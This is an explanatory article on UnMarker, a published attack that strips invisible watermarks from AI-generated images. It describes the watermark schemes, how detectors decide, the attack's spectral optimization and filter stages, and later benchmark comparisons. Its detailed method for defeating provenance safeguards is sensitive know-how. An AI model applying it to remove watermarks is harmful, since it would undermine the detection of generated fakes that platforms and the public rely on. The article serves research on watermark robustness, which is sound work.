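# UnMarker: an attack that removes invisible watermarks from AI-generated images

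## Invisible image watermarks before UnMarker

UnMarker is an attack that removes invisible watermarks from AI-generated images. An invisible watermark is a signal that a company or model embeds in the images it generates so that software can recognize them later, but people can't see it. Kassis and Hengartner (2024), at the University of Waterloo in Canada, described the attack in *UnMarker* in May of that year, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, published the paper in 2025. The attack drew attention because it requires no knowledge of the watermarking system and no access to the program that checks for the watermark. It also worked, at least part of the time, on two watermarks that earlier attacks under the same restrictions had mostly failed to remove. Before the attack appeared, large AI companies had pledged to the White House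 to watermark what they generate.

### Why companies turned to watermarks

The older way to identify generated images was passive detection, which looks for flaws such as inconsistent lighting, impossible perspective or faint statistical traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. Passive detectors tend to fail on images from unfamiliar generators, and better generators leave fewer flaws. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Stable Signature* that the best passive detector they knew of caught about half of generated images while wrongly flagging one genuine image in a hundred. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about 10 million.

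A company that watermarks its images doesn't have to guess what a fake looks like. It marks every image its system generates and later checks suspicious images for the mark. Because training a first-rate image generator is so expensive, this approach assumes that most people who want a convincing fake will use a company's service, which gives them only marked images. The assumption doesn't cover people who run an openly released model on their own computers. Fernandez and colleagues pointed out that anyone with the source code of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, could switch off its watermark by disabling a single line.

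Every scheme has an encoder, which puts the watermark into an image, and a detector, which later checks whether an image contains it. In some schemes the encoder is a separate program that edits a finished image. In others, the developers modify the image generator itself so that every image it produces carries the watermark.

### How a detector decides

Most of these watermarks are strings of bits. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) introduced one that carries 100 bits. Its decoder returns 100 bits from any image, even an unwatermarked one. In that case, about 50 of the bits will match the true message by chance, so the detector needs a threshold high enough that unwatermarked images rarely reach it.

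For a message of *n* bits, the chance that pure guessing gets *k* or more of them right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

The formula printed in the UnMarker paper mistakenly has *k* in place of *i* inside the binomial coefficient. With *n* = 100, random guessing matches at least 62 bits about 1.05% of the time and at least 63 bits about 0.6% of the time. Kassis and Hengartner required at least 63 correct bits because they wanted a false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked images wrongly flagged) below 1%. Shorter messages need a larger share of matches because the proportion of bits matched by chance varies more. A 30-bit message needs 22 matches, or 73%.

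The sum is valid only if the bits read from an unmarked image behave like fair, independent coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that the decoder they started from gave biased and correlated bits on ordinary images, and they had to add a correction step before the formula held.

The threshold is also a policy choice. A false alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a large platform. Fernandez and colleagues required 41 matching bits for their own 48-bit watermark, which keeps the rate below one in a million, whereas 33 are enough at the 1% level. The looser threshold is harder for an attack to beat, because the attacker must spoil more bits before the image escapes detection. The attacker can still succeed without erasing the message. Against StegaStamp, reducing the matches from nearly 100 to 62 is enough.

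### Frequency, amplitude and phase

The designs below, and the attacks on them, depend on a second way of describing an image. Take a photograph of a tiled roof under a clear sky. Across the sky the brightness drifts slowly, over hundreds of pixels. At the edge of a tile it jumps within one or two. The Fourier transform rewrites the photograph as a sum of waves, with long, gentle waves (low frequencies) doing most of the work in the sky and short, rapid ones (high frequencies) supplying the sharp edges. This description is the image's spectrum. For an image *I* that is *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high,

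$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x,y} I(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W + vy/H)} = A(u,v)\, e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the number of times a wave repeats across the image's width and height, respectively. The amplitude *A* is the wave's strength, and the phase *φ* determines where its crests fall. Shifting the whole photograph sideways, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, changes the phases but not the amplitudes.

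Photographs of different things have similar amplitudes, which are large at low frequencies and fall as the frequency rises, because most of the world consists of continuous surfaces with relatively few edges. Their phases have little in common, because phase determines where everything in the picture is. The argument behind UnMarker starts from this contrast.

A watermark designer must trade invisibility against robustness when choosing which frequencies to alter. Fine detail, which corresponds to high frequencies, contains little energy, so a small change there can carry a signal and still go unseen among edges, such as those of tiles. But ordinary image processing discards fine detail first. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds off high frequencies more coarsely than low ones. A watermark in the low frequencies survives compression better, but it alters smooth areas such as the sky,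 where people notice changes.

### StegaStamp

Tancik and colleagues originally built StegaStamp for printed photographs, not AI-generated images. They wanted to hide web links in the photographs so that someone could point a phone at a poster and open a page. The mark therefore had to survive being printed and then photographed, even in bad lighting or at an angle.

They built on HiDDeN, in which Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) had trained two neural networks together, one to hide a message in a picture and the other to read it. Between the two, a layer damages the picture by cropping, blurring or compressing it, so the networks learn to hide the message in a way that survives the damage. A third network learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the first to make the message harder to detect.

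StegaStamp's encoder takes a 400-by-400-pixel picture and a 100-bit message. It spreads the message into an array the size of the picture and computes a faint overlay, which it adds to the original. During training, a simulation of printing and photographing shifts the marked picture's corners as if the camera were held at an angle, blurs the picture, alters its colors, adds noise and compresses it. The decoder then estimates the message from the distorted picture. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a weighted sum of four terms. The first measures the size of the overlay. The second is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, where lower means more alike. The third comes from a critic network trained to spot marked pictures, and the fourth measures errors in the recovered message. Tancik and colleagues found that the networks learned best when the weights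 on the three appearance terms started at zero. This let the decoder learn to read a conspicuous mark before the encoder learned to make it subtle.

They tested the result with three printers, three screens and three cameras. Over 1,890 photographs, the decoder read an average of 98.7% of the bits correctly. This accuracy depended on the simulated damage used in training. On photographs of prints, a version trained without it did no better than guessing, and HiDDeN, whose training included no tilting or warping, got 65% of its bits right. The inventors acknowledged that the robustness makes the mark sometimes visible in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky.

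### Tree-Ring

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) adds a watermark without altering the finished image. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges. The text prompt guides the process, but the starting noise determines much of the layout. If the prompt "a dog on a bike" is run twice with different noise, the two images will show different dogs on different bikes.

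Tree-Ring hides its pattern in that noise. The model's owner takes the Fourier transform of the noise, overwrites a disc at its low-frequency center with a secret key, inverts the transform, and generates the image as usual. The key consists of concentric rings, hence the name, with a single value along each ring. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged. The owner draws the ring values from the same bell curve as ordinary noise, so the altered noise remains close to the model's usual input.

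To check an image, the owner runs the diffusion model backwards and recovers an estimate of the starting noise. This works tolerably well without the original prompt. The detector takes the Fourier transform of the estimate, $\mathcal{F}(x'_T)$, and measures its average distance from the key *k*\* over the disc *M*:

$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left| k^*_i - \mathcal{F}(x'_T)_i \right|$$

A distance below the threshold means the watermark is present. Because there are no bits to count, Wen and colleagues derived the probability that an unmarked image would come this close to the key by chance, which lets the owner set the false positive rate.

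The Tree-Ring paper averaged its Stable Diffusion results over untouched images and six kinds of manipulation, including rotation, heavy cropping and JPEG compression. With false positives held at 1%, the detector recognized 69% of images with Tree-Ring watermarks. For three older watermarks, the rate was 45% for the best and 9% and 26% for the other two, which were classical methods of the type that Stable Diffusion then used.

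Checking for the mark requires running the model backwards, so only the model's owner can do it. This keeps attackers from testing whether they have removed the mark, but it also keeps journalists and platforms from checking images themselves. Tree-Ring has little ability to tell users apart, too. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that the work introducing RingID, a later watermark, gave evidence that Tree-Ring struggles to distinguish between keys.

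### Four marks built into the generator, and a disputed dividing line

The remaining schemes that UnMarker targets all alter the generator, so that nobody can remove the watermark by skipping a step at the end.

In Stable Signature, Fernandez and colleagues retrain only a diffusion model's decoder, which turns the model's compressed internal representation into pixels, so that every output contains a fixed 48-bit signature. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) introduced pivotal tuning watermarking (PTW), which likewise marks an already trained generator and doesn't need the original training data. They also showed that someone with the generator's parameters can remove the watermark with almost no loss of image quality.

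Ning Yu's group developed two schemes. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues watermarked the training images and found that a generator trained on them reproduced the mark in everything it made. In *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020), Yu and colleagues found a way to make many copies of a generator, each with its own fingerprint, so that a fake could be traced to the copy that made it.

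Kassis and Hengartner sort the seven schemes into two classes. A non-semantic watermark leaves the image's visible content unchanged, while a semantic watermark may change the image's structure or content.

| Scheme | Message length | Bits that must match | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 30 bits | 73% | non-semantic |
| PTW | 40 bits | 70% | non-semantic |
| Stable Signature | 48 bits | 69% | non-semantic |
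| Yu et al., marked training images | 100 bits | 63% | non-semantic |
| Yu et al., many fingerprinted copies | 128 bits | 61% | non-semantic |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 63% | semantic |
| Tree-Ring | no bits | distance from key | semantic |

The word "semantic" fits Tree-Ring, where the mark helps determine what the picture shows. It fits StegaStamp less well, because StegaStamp, a close relative of HiDDeN, edits a finished picture without changing what it shows. Kassis and Hengartner class StegaStamp as semantic because its changes to texture are larger and more visible, and because earlier studies had already grouped it with Tree-Ring as unusually hard to remove. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) calls the division an "operational taxonomy", which seems about right, since it groups watermarks by how they behave under attack at least as much as by how they work.

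### What attackers could do by early 2024

The most practical attacks of the time were regeneration attacks, which add noise to an image to overwhelm its faint watermark. A generative model that has learned what images look like then rebuilds the picture without the mark. Zhao and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023. Saberi and colleagues explored similar attacks, and the WAVES benchmark, a set of standard tests for watermark robustness, included attacks that repeat the process several times. According to Kassis and Hengartner, all three studies found non-semantic watermarks vulnerable, and the attacks are mathematically guaranteed to remove such watermarks if they add enough noise.

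Semantic watermarks largely survived, perhaps because a model that faithfully rebuilds a picture's layout and broad textures also rebuilds a mark that resides in them. WAVES did weaken Tree-Ring, but only with distortion that Kassis and Hengartner, who had a competing method, considered too heavy for a usable attack. Others shared their general view that semantic watermarks were sturdier.

Other attacks could be powerful when the attacker had more than the marked image. WEVADE repeatedly altered an image and checked each version with the detector, so it fails if the company keeps its detector private. Lukas and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a generator similar to the company's in design and training data. Saberi and colleagues also trained a substitute detector and attacked that instead, but the training required unwatermarked images from the same company, which a company that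 marks all its images doesn't release. Hu and colleagues avoided this requirement by training between 40 and 100 substitutes, all for the same type of watermark as the target. Regeneration was the only practical option for an attacker who had just a marked image, and it was least effective against StegaStamp and Tree-Ring.

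## How UnMarker works

Kassis and Hengartner assume an attacker who has a watermarked image and can rent a powerful graphics processor for a short time. The image comes from a company's service that accepts a text prompt and returns a finished image with the watermark already in it, without revealing the steps in between. The attacker doesn't know which watermark the company uses, has no unmarked images from its generator, and can't afford to train a comparable one. Security researchers call an attack under these conditions black-box. UnMarker is also query-free, meaning that the attacker never uses the detector to check an image. This matters because companies may let only employees and trusted partners use their detectors.

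The attack takes up to five minutes per image on a high-end processor. Kassis and Hengartner quote a rental price of $32.77 an hour, so each image costs less than $3. Iqbal later needed three to four hours to run one stage of the attack on 50 images, or about four minutes per image.

An attacker without access to the detector can't check whether the watermark is gone, and so doesn't know when to stop. The attacker therefore has to change the image as much as possible without spoiling it, and has to decide beforehand what to change. Kassis and Hengartner chose what to change by reasoning about what any detector has to do.

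### The argument for amplitudes

A detector has limited computing power, so it can examine only a finite set of properties, which it must be able to find in every image. Kassis and Hengartner call this set the universal carrier. In watermarked images, the values of these properties follow a pattern that rarely occurs in other images. An attacker who knows the carrier can change the values so they no longer follow the pattern, without knowing what the pattern is.

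Kassis and Hengartner identify the carrier by eliminating candidates that can't meet three requirements. The watermark has to work on pictures of any subject, add no unnatural blemishes, and survive ordinary handling such as cropping, blurring and compression.

Pixel values differ too much from picture to picture to carry an invisible watermark. To give a snowfield and a street at night the same identifying pixel values, an encoder would have to alter at least one of them heavily, and people would notice. The encoder could hide heavy changes in a few scattered pixels or in the background, but noise would destroy the scattered changes and cropping would remove those in the background. Local texture also varies too much, since a given corner may be sky in one picture and fur in the next, and so do the phases of a picture's spatial frequencies.

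That leaves the amplitudes of the whole image. They follow a similar curve in nearly all photographs, so an encoder can make the same small adjustment to any photograph. Every region contributes to each amplitude, so losing a few pixels makes little difference.

Kassis and Hengartner also hypothesize that the two classes of watermark alter amplitudes at different frequencies. Non-semantic watermarks must leave the visible content alone, so they probably use high frequencies, where small changes are easiest to hide. Semantic watermarks may alter the content, so they can use low frequencies, which are more robust. As evidence, they show the differences between original and watermarked faces. Stable Signature's changes follow wrinkles, hair and a mustache, while StegaStamp's cover the whole picture and include gradual shifts in skin texture that look like extra wrinkles. Tree-Ring's watermarked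 image may show something different from the unmarked one, so the two can't be compared this way. The evidence for Tree-Ring is instead that disturbing low frequencies weakened the mark.

### Maximum change within a visual limit

With the carrier identified, Kassis and Hengartner turn watermark removal into an optimization problem:

$$x_{nw} = \underset{x'}{\arg\max}\; \ell_F(x_w, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_d(x_w, x') \le t$$

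$x_w$ is the watermarked image and *x'* is a candidate replacement. The function $\ell_F$ measures how much the spectrum has changed, $\ell_d$ measures how different the two images look, and *t* is the largest visible difference allowed. The formula does not include the watermark itself. The program improves the candidate in small steps, much as a developer trains a neural network. It considers only the spectral change unless the visible difference exceeds *t*, when a penalty pulls the candidate back toward $x_w$.

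The full attack has three parts: mild cropping, a high-frequency stage and a low-frequency stage. An attacker who doesn't know the watermark's class needs both frequency stages. Kassis and Hengartner added the cropping because the frequency stages may miss watermarks that depend on position. They also argue that spectral watermarks leave some of their signal in the background, so trimming the edges weakens the mark and lets the frequency stages distort the image less.

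In the high-frequency stage, the program changes pixels directly. It maximizes what Kassis and Hengartner call the Direct Fourier Loss, which adds up the sizes of the differences between two spectra:

$$\mathrm{DFL}(x, y) = \lVert FT(x) - FT(y) \rVert_1$$

The formula gives every frequency the same weight, but the attack mainly affects high frequencies. Kassis and Hengartner attribute this to the small amount of energy there, which means that the watermark's own footprint must be small too. The mathematics supports this explanation. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so if the program adds a change *δ* to the watermarked image, the loss is $\lVert FT(\delta) \rVert_1$ and doesn't depend on the picture. For a given sum of squared pixel changes, the loss is largest when the change spreads evenly across all frequencies. An even change barely affects the large low-frequency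 amplitudes but can swamp the small high-frequency ones.

A single bright speck on a black background also has a perfectly even spectrum, which may be why Kassis and Hengartner had trouble with isolated specks. They limit visible change mainly with a measure from the LPIPS family, which can miss a lone pixel that stands out. They therefore also limit the ordinary geometric distance between the original and altered images. This distance is a poor guide to appearance, but it rises quickly when one pixel changes a lot.

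### Why low frequencies need filters

A low-frequency wave extends over many pixels, so the program must shift those pixels together to change it. Direct optimization tends to push neighboring pixels in different directions. Suppose the program changes each of 100 neighboring pixels by one brightness level, up or down at random. Their average will typically move by only about a tenth of a level, compared with a full level if they all moved the same way. The uncoordinated changes use up the visible change allowed but barely alter the low-frequency waves.

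Kassis and Hengartner say that restricting the Direct Fourier Loss to low frequencies wouldn't solve this, because the program would change one region heavily, reach the visual limit and get stuck. It needs a way to spread the change over the image.

They found it in filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors:

$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{m,n} w_{ij}(m,n)\; x(i+m,\, j+n)$$

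The weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. An ordinary blur uses the same weights at every pixel, so a blur strong enough to damage a watermark also ruins the eyes in a portrait. A guided filter protects edges by reducing the weight of any neighbor whose color differs sharply from the central pixel's. But it still follows a fixed rule that doesn't account for which parts of a picture matter to people.

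UnMarker learns a separate set of filter weights for each pixel. The visual measure guides the learning, so the filters can act strongly where it registers little difference and weakly where it registers a lot. Kassis and Hengartner kept the guided filter's edge protection in case the visual measure was wrong. They also chained several filters of different shapes, because a watermark may vary in different directions in different images. The program still changes pixels directly, but it now passes those changes through the filters, which spread each one over the surrounding pixels to create the smooth disturbance that the attack requires. Without the filters, the attack failed to remove StegaStamp watermarks.

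Two further losses guide the learning. The mean-pooling loss divides both images into small patches and compares the average of each patch:

$$\mathrm{MPL}(x,y) = \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{y} \rVert_1$$

The bars stand for the grids of patch averages. The program raises this loss by changing groups of pixels together, and Kassis and Hengartner rely on the large number of patches to spread out the change. But the program could also raise the loss by making every pixel slightly brighter, which would leave the differences between pixels, and the watermark in them, intact.

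The filter-regularization loss prevents this by penalizing the distance between each pixel and the median of its neighborhood, which flattens the gentle variations where a low-frequency watermark may be. It wouldn't be enough alone either, because it doesn't determine what the medians should be. The visual limit would keep them close to their old values, which the watermark had already influenced. Together, the two losses move whole patches away from their old averages while smoothing the variation inside them.

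This smoothing can be visible. *FDDWAN* (2026), which introduced a competing attack, reports noticeable smoothing and loss of local detail in UnMarker's results. Iqbal ran the low-frequency stage on images watermarked with StegaStamp and compared a face with a picture of an object. Their LPIPS scores were similar, but the face was visibly more distorted. Iqbal had allowed the attack about as much distortion as the watermarks caused, so the comparison is better evidence about LPIPS than about UnMarker when it is set to minimize distortion. The filters can preserve only the details that LPIPS captures, and people are very sensitive to distortion in faces.

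### Weak points in the carrier argument

The argument makes it plausible, but does not prove, that robust watermarks use amplitudes. Kassis and Hengartner call its steps hypotheses and cite the attack's success as support.

The argument by elimination is weaker than it seems, because pixels and spectrum describe the same image, so every change to an amplitude also changes pixels. Pixel values can also hold a watermark even though each one varies with the content, because a detector can combine many of them. Suppose the detector has a secret list that randomly assigns a plus to half the pixels of a 400-by-400 image and a minus to the other half, and it adds up the brightness values with those signs. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels around its average, the picture's content will shift the total by roughly 20,000, up or down. An encoder that raises every plus pixel by one level and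 lowers every minus pixel by one level adds 160,000. This faint mark consists of pixel values and works on almost any picture.

Shifting the picture by one pixel would misalign the signs and destroy this signal, so Kassis and Hengartner could still reject the design as fragile. But their argument against using pixel values would then depend on cropping and shifting, because differences in content aren't enough to rule them out, and a designer might find a way to realign the image before checking for the watermark.

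One of the seven watermarks Kassis and Hengartner tested, the scheme from Yu's group that marks a generator's training images, is a real example. It withstood both spectral stages and every ordinary manipulation except cropping, which defeated it on its own. They conclude that the mark is spatial and that the scheme therefore fails their standard of robustness. This is consistent, but it means their definition of "robust" excludes the counterexample. In their defense, the generator they tested produces only faces, and they had allowed that a spatial mark might work on a narrow range of similar pictures.

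Rotating an image moves the amplitudes to new positions in the spectrum but leaves their sizes largely intact, so a detector that relied only on the total strength of each frequency band should still find the watermark. Yet Zhao and colleagues, who proposed regeneration attacks, found that rotation breaks some robust schemes. Kassis and Hengartner reply that the networks learn to use amplitudes because developers train them to survive damage, not because anyone designs them to. A network trained without rotated images may learn the upright position as part of the mark. They add that a company can easily notice a rotated image and straighten it before checking for the watermark.

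The reply is reasonable, but it is also a concession that a trained detector may depend on more than amplitudes. Tree-Ring's detector does, because it compares its key with Fourier coefficients that have phases as well as amplitudes. These coefficients describe the starting noise, not the finished image. Tree-Ring's weak point may still be the amplitudes in the image, but this doesn't follow from its design.

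Kassis and Hengartner also argue that small changes are enough to break a watermark, because its pattern must be narrow to keep unmarked images from matching it by accident. But a pattern that unmarked images rarely match can still tolerate a lot of damage. StegaStamp's detector, for instance, accepts an image even when 37 of the watermark's 100 bits are wrong. Only a test can show whether an invisible change is large enough to remove a given watermark.

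### What the attack's success can prove

If UnMarker changed only amplitudes, its success would be strong evidence that watermarks depend on them. It changes other things as well. For a single frequency with amplitudes *A* and *B* in the two images and a phase difference of *θ*, the square of the difference that enters the Direct Fourier Loss is

$$\left| A - B e^{i\theta} \right|^2 = (A-B)^2 + 2AB\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

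The second term depends on phase, so it can be large even when the amplitudes are equal. For example, if the bright pixel in a four-pixel row (1, 0, 0, 0) moves one place to the right, the row becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and its spectrum changes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, −*i*, −1, *i*). All the amplitudes are still 1, but the differences have sizes 0, √2, 2 and √2, so the loss is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Kassis and Hengartner correctly describe the loss as maximizing the size of the spectral differences, and infer that the amplitudes will differ. They probably will in practice, but a large loss doesn't guarantee it.

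The low-frequency stage provides even less direct evidence, because neither of its two special losses measures the spectrum. One compares the average brightness of patches at fixed positions, and the other compares pixels with their neighbors. Kassis and Hengartner tried to protect phase in this stage, since phase changes are easier to see. They made the learned weights symmetric around each pixel because a symmetric filter is supposed to change only amplitudes. This isn't quite true even for a filter that is the same everywhere. For example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbors swaps light and dark in a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, which is a phase change. The protection is also approximate because UnMarker's filters vary across the image, although Kassis and Hengartner expect them to be similar at neighboring pixels of similar importance.

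Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that Kassis and Hengartner don't adequately explain why cropping helps against semantic watermarks. They suspect that Tree-Ring's signal is concentrated near the edges of the image. But Kassis and Hengartner do offer much the same explanation when they call Tree-Ring's use of unimportant regions a flaw. If the position of the signal matters that much, overall amplitudes can't fully explain why the attack works.

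The division between high and low frequencies has better independent support. Iqbal embedded HiDDeN and StegaStamp watermarks in the same 50 images, in both orders, and ran each spectral stage separately. Before the attack, the detectors read at least 98% of each watermark's bits correctly. The high-frequency stage reduced HiDDeN's bit accuracy to between 60% and 66%, close to the 58% its detector scored on unmarked images, while StegaStamp's stayed at 96% or more. The low-frequency stage reduced StegaStamp's accuracy to between 58% and 64%, but it also lowered HiDDeN's to just under 90%, so the separation isn't perfect. The experiment shows that the two stages damage different watermarks, as Kassis and Hengartner predicted, but it can't distinguish amplitude from phase.

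The claim that the carrier is universal has held up less well for other watermarks. *MarkNull* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports that UnMarker works against certain watermarks added to finished images but doesn't generalize beyond the kinds of embedding traces it targets.

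## What the tests found, 2024 to 2026

Kassis and Hengartner tested UnMarker on 100 random watermarked images from each of the seven schemes. All seven are open-source. The researchers also asked companies for access to commercial systems but got no reply. PTW and the two schemes from Yu's group generated faces, while Stable Signature and Tree-Ring made pictures from text prompts. StegaStamp and HiDDeN can mark any picture, so they were tested on ordinary photographs.

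The researchers measured each scheme's detection rate, the share of watermarked images that the detector flags. They allowed fewer than 1% false positives for every scheme except Tree-Ring. For Tree-Ring they allowed 2%, double the rate its inventors had used, which made the attack harder. They judged image quality mainly by LPIPS and took a score of 0.15 or less to mean no visible change. UnMarker uses similar measures to limit how much it changes an image, so they scored its results with a version of LPIPS that the attack doesn't use. This makes the scores more trustworthy, though different versions may miss the same flaws.

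### Results of the full attack

Before the attack, the detectors flagged every watermarked image. The table shows the results after cropping and both frequency stages.

| Scheme | Detection rate after attack | Bits read correctly, on average | Bits that must match | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu et al., many fingerprinted copies | 31% | 59% | 61% | 0.15 |
| Yu et al., marked training images | 0% | 53% | 63% | 0.10 |
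| HiDDeN | 0% | 58% | 73% | 0.08 |
| PTW | 11% | 63% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 53% | 69% | 0.05 |
| StegaStamp | 43% | 61% | 63% | 0.08 |
| Tree-Ring | 40% | no bits | distance from key | 0.10 |

Three of these results are weak evidence of UnMarker's effectiveness, because ordinary editing also brought the detection rate below 50%. Cropping alone reduced it to zero for the scheme that marks training images, though other versions of that scheme may resist editing better, since Yu's group had tested its resistance on a different generator. A moderate blur cut HiDDeN's rate to 5%, and coarse rounding of pixel values cut PTW's to 46%.

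The other four schemes are a better test of UnMarker because they resist ordinary edits. StegaStamp, Tree-Ring and Yu's fingerprinted copies kept a 100% detection rate through every ordinary edit that Kassis and Hengartner tried. Stable Signature stayed at 99% or more unless the edit was heavy enough to spoil the picture.

### What each stage contributed

Tests of partial versions of the attack show which stage works against which watermark. When combined with cropping, the high-frequency stage left StegaStamp's detection rate at 100% and Tree-Ring's at 99%, while the low-frequency stage lowered them to 43% and 55%.

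The pattern reversed for the four non-semantic schemes that survive cropping. The low-frequency stage with cropping left at least 98% of their images detectable. The high-frequency stage with cropping left 33% detectable for Yu's fingerprinted copies and 11% or less for the others.

Adding the high-frequency stage to the low-frequency one did not change StegaStamp's detection rate, but it lowered Tree-Ring's from 55% to 40%. Kassis and Hengartner infer that a small part of Tree-Ring's watermark is in the high frequencies. A difference of 15 images in 100 could be partly due to chance, but Pleimling and colleagues later saw a similar drop, from 26 of 91 images detected to 16.

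Without the learned filters, the detection rate stayed at 100% for StegaStamp and 86% for Tree-Ring. StegaStamp's decoder still read 93% of the bits correctly, compared with 94% after cropping alone, so the version without filters added almost nothing to the effect of the crop. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this version also changed the pictures less than the full attack did, with an LPIPS of 0.04, but Kassis and Hengartner found that allowing slightly more change didn't help.

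### Why cropping matters so much for Tree-Ring

Cropping alone left Tree-Ring's detection rate at 100%, and the two frequency stages without cropping left it at 98%. All three together brought it down to 40%.

The distances from the key show how two steps that have little effect alone can add up to a successful attack. Kassis and Hengartner report the inverse of the distance, which is converted back here. An untouched image was about 45 units from the key, and the detector accepted anything within 71. Cropping moved the average image to about 65, and the frequency stages without cropping moved it to about 63. Each used up most of the margin without crossing the threshold. The full attack moved the average image to about 71, at the threshold. Removing StegaStamp depended less on cropping, since the frequency stages alone cut its detection rate to 59%.

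Pleimling and colleagues confirmed this in February 2026, when they compared UnMarker with their own attack, which uses general-purpose image models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They couldn't obtain a trained copy of StegaStamp, so they tested only Tree-Ring. They used 91 images because GPT-4o's safety filter wrongly rejected nine of the original 100.

Which attack worked better depended on cropping, a simple step that both could use. Without cropping, UnMarker left 90% of the images detectable and GPT-4o left 68%. With cropping, UnMarker left 18% and GPT-4o left 56%.

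The difference between the 18% and the 40% in the original tests is probably due mostly to the threshold, since the average distance from the key was about 71 in both. Pleimling and colleagues held false positives to 1%, which meant accepting only images within 68.5 of the key. So many attacked images were near the threshold that a small shift in it changes the result for many of them.

Pleimling and colleagues suspect that Tree-Ring's signal is concentrated near the edges of the image. They had found an extreme case of this kind of spatial bias in VINE, another watermark, which a very slight crop almost destroyed. But Tree-Ring survives cropping alone, so the edges can't hold all of its signal.

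Cropping also shifts the rest of the picture relative to the frame, and enlarging the picture to its old size stretches every wave in it. Tree-Ring's rings have to match at fixed frequencies, so stretching could weaken the match even if the signal were spread evenly. The tests on Tree-Ring don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Kassis and Hengartner also found that cropping damaged watermarks more in small images. Cropping reduced bit accuracy from 98% to 75% for Yu's fingerprinted copies and from 99% to 87% for HiDDeN, both of which use small images. PTW and Stable Signature, which use larger ones, lost only a few points. The researchers attribute this to small images having fewer edges near the center where a watermark can hide, so more of the signal ends up in the background. This is plausible, but the schemes also differ in design, so comparing them can't show how much of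 the effect comes from size.

### Comparison with other attacks

Kassis and Hengartner also tested regeneration, using a diffusion model and the same cropping. For large images, they limited its strength based on an earlier study of how much noise a picture can take before it changes too much. Regeneration left 95% of StegaStamp images and 79% of Tree-Ring images detectable. It also changed the pictures more than UnMarker did, with LPIPS scores of 0.33 and 0.31, compared with 0.08 and 0.10. In the published samples, regeneration gave one face extra teeth and removed freckles from another.

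UnMarker and regeneration with cropping were about equally good at removing non-semantic watermarks. Regeneration with cropping left at most 16% of images detectable for any of the five schemes. For Yu's fingerprinted copies, it left 8% detectable, while UnMarker left 31%. But UnMarker's images stayed closer to the originals, at least as measured by LPIPS.

A second quality score, Fréchet inception distance (FID), gave a different ranking. FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower scores are better. Regeneration scored better than UnMarker for five of the seven schemes, including both semantic ones. For Tree-Ring, regeneration with cropping scored 41 and UnMarker 61. Kassis and Hengartner gave FID less weight because it can't compare a picture with its own original. This is a fair reason, but their claim of superior quality then depends mostly on LPIPS.

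Pleimling and colleagues used a third score, BRISQUE, which rates a picture from 0 to 100 without comparing it to an original; lower is again better. UnMarker's low-frequency stage with cropping scored 16, but adding the high-frequency stage raised this to 68. The team's GPT-4o attack with cropping scored 8. The high-frequency stage may leave fine noise that has little effect on LPIPS.

GPT-4o's pictures were cleaner but less faithful to the originals. In one example, the result was still a white tiger wearing a crown, but it was visibly a different picture. The change could matter to someone who needs a particular face or scene to stay the same, though not to someone who needs any convincing picture of the subject.

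In *DEMARK*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) criticized UnMarker for noticeable loss of quality and for taking up to five minutes per image. They cited another paper for the loss of quality and didn't include UnMarker in their own experiments, but the criticism is consistent with the smoothing reported in *FDDWAN*. The criticism of UnMarker's speed is fair, since their own attack, DeMark, takes about 0.6 seconds per image once trained.

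DeMark reduced the average detection rate over eight schemes from 100% to 32.9%, with false positives held to 0.1%. Only two of the eight, PTW and Stable Signature, were also in the original UnMarker tests. DeMark left 26% of PTW images and 25% of Stable Signature images detectable. UnMarker had left 11% and 4%, even though its tests used looser detection thresholds, which are harder for an attacker to beat.

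The two sets of tests used different images, and PTW's generator produced animal faces in one and human faces in the other. The figures therefore don't show which attack is stronger, but they don't suggest that UnMarker removes less. Song and colleagues didn't test StegaStamp or Tree-Ring, the watermarks UnMarker is best known for its results against.

### Does UnMarker erase the watermark or hide it?

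Kassis and Hengartner claim that UnMarker removes watermarks rather than just masking them. If it only masked them, a company might be able to undo the masking and use its detector as before. They tested this with purification, a defensive use of regeneration in which the company rebuilds a suspicious image before the detector checks it. Purification can undo small changes an attacker made to fool a detector, and StegaStamp and Tree-Ring watermarks can survive a gentle version of it.

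Purifying 100 attacked images for each scheme lowered detection further, from 43% to 15% for StegaStamp and from 40% to 16% for Tree-Ring.

This rules out one way of recovering the watermarks, but most of the attacked images may still contain traces too weak to meet the detector's threshold. After the full attack, StegaStamp's decoder still read an average of 61% of the bits correctly, when chance would give 50%. The low-frequency stage left similar traces in Iqbal's later test.

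A company might still be able to detect the watermark by combining several images. Suppose it suspects that ten pictures from one account all carried the same 100-bit message. At the average match rate after the attack, about 615 of their 1,000 bits would match that message. Fair coin flips would produce 540 or more matches less than 1% of the time, so the ten pictures together would probably reveal the watermark even if none did alone.

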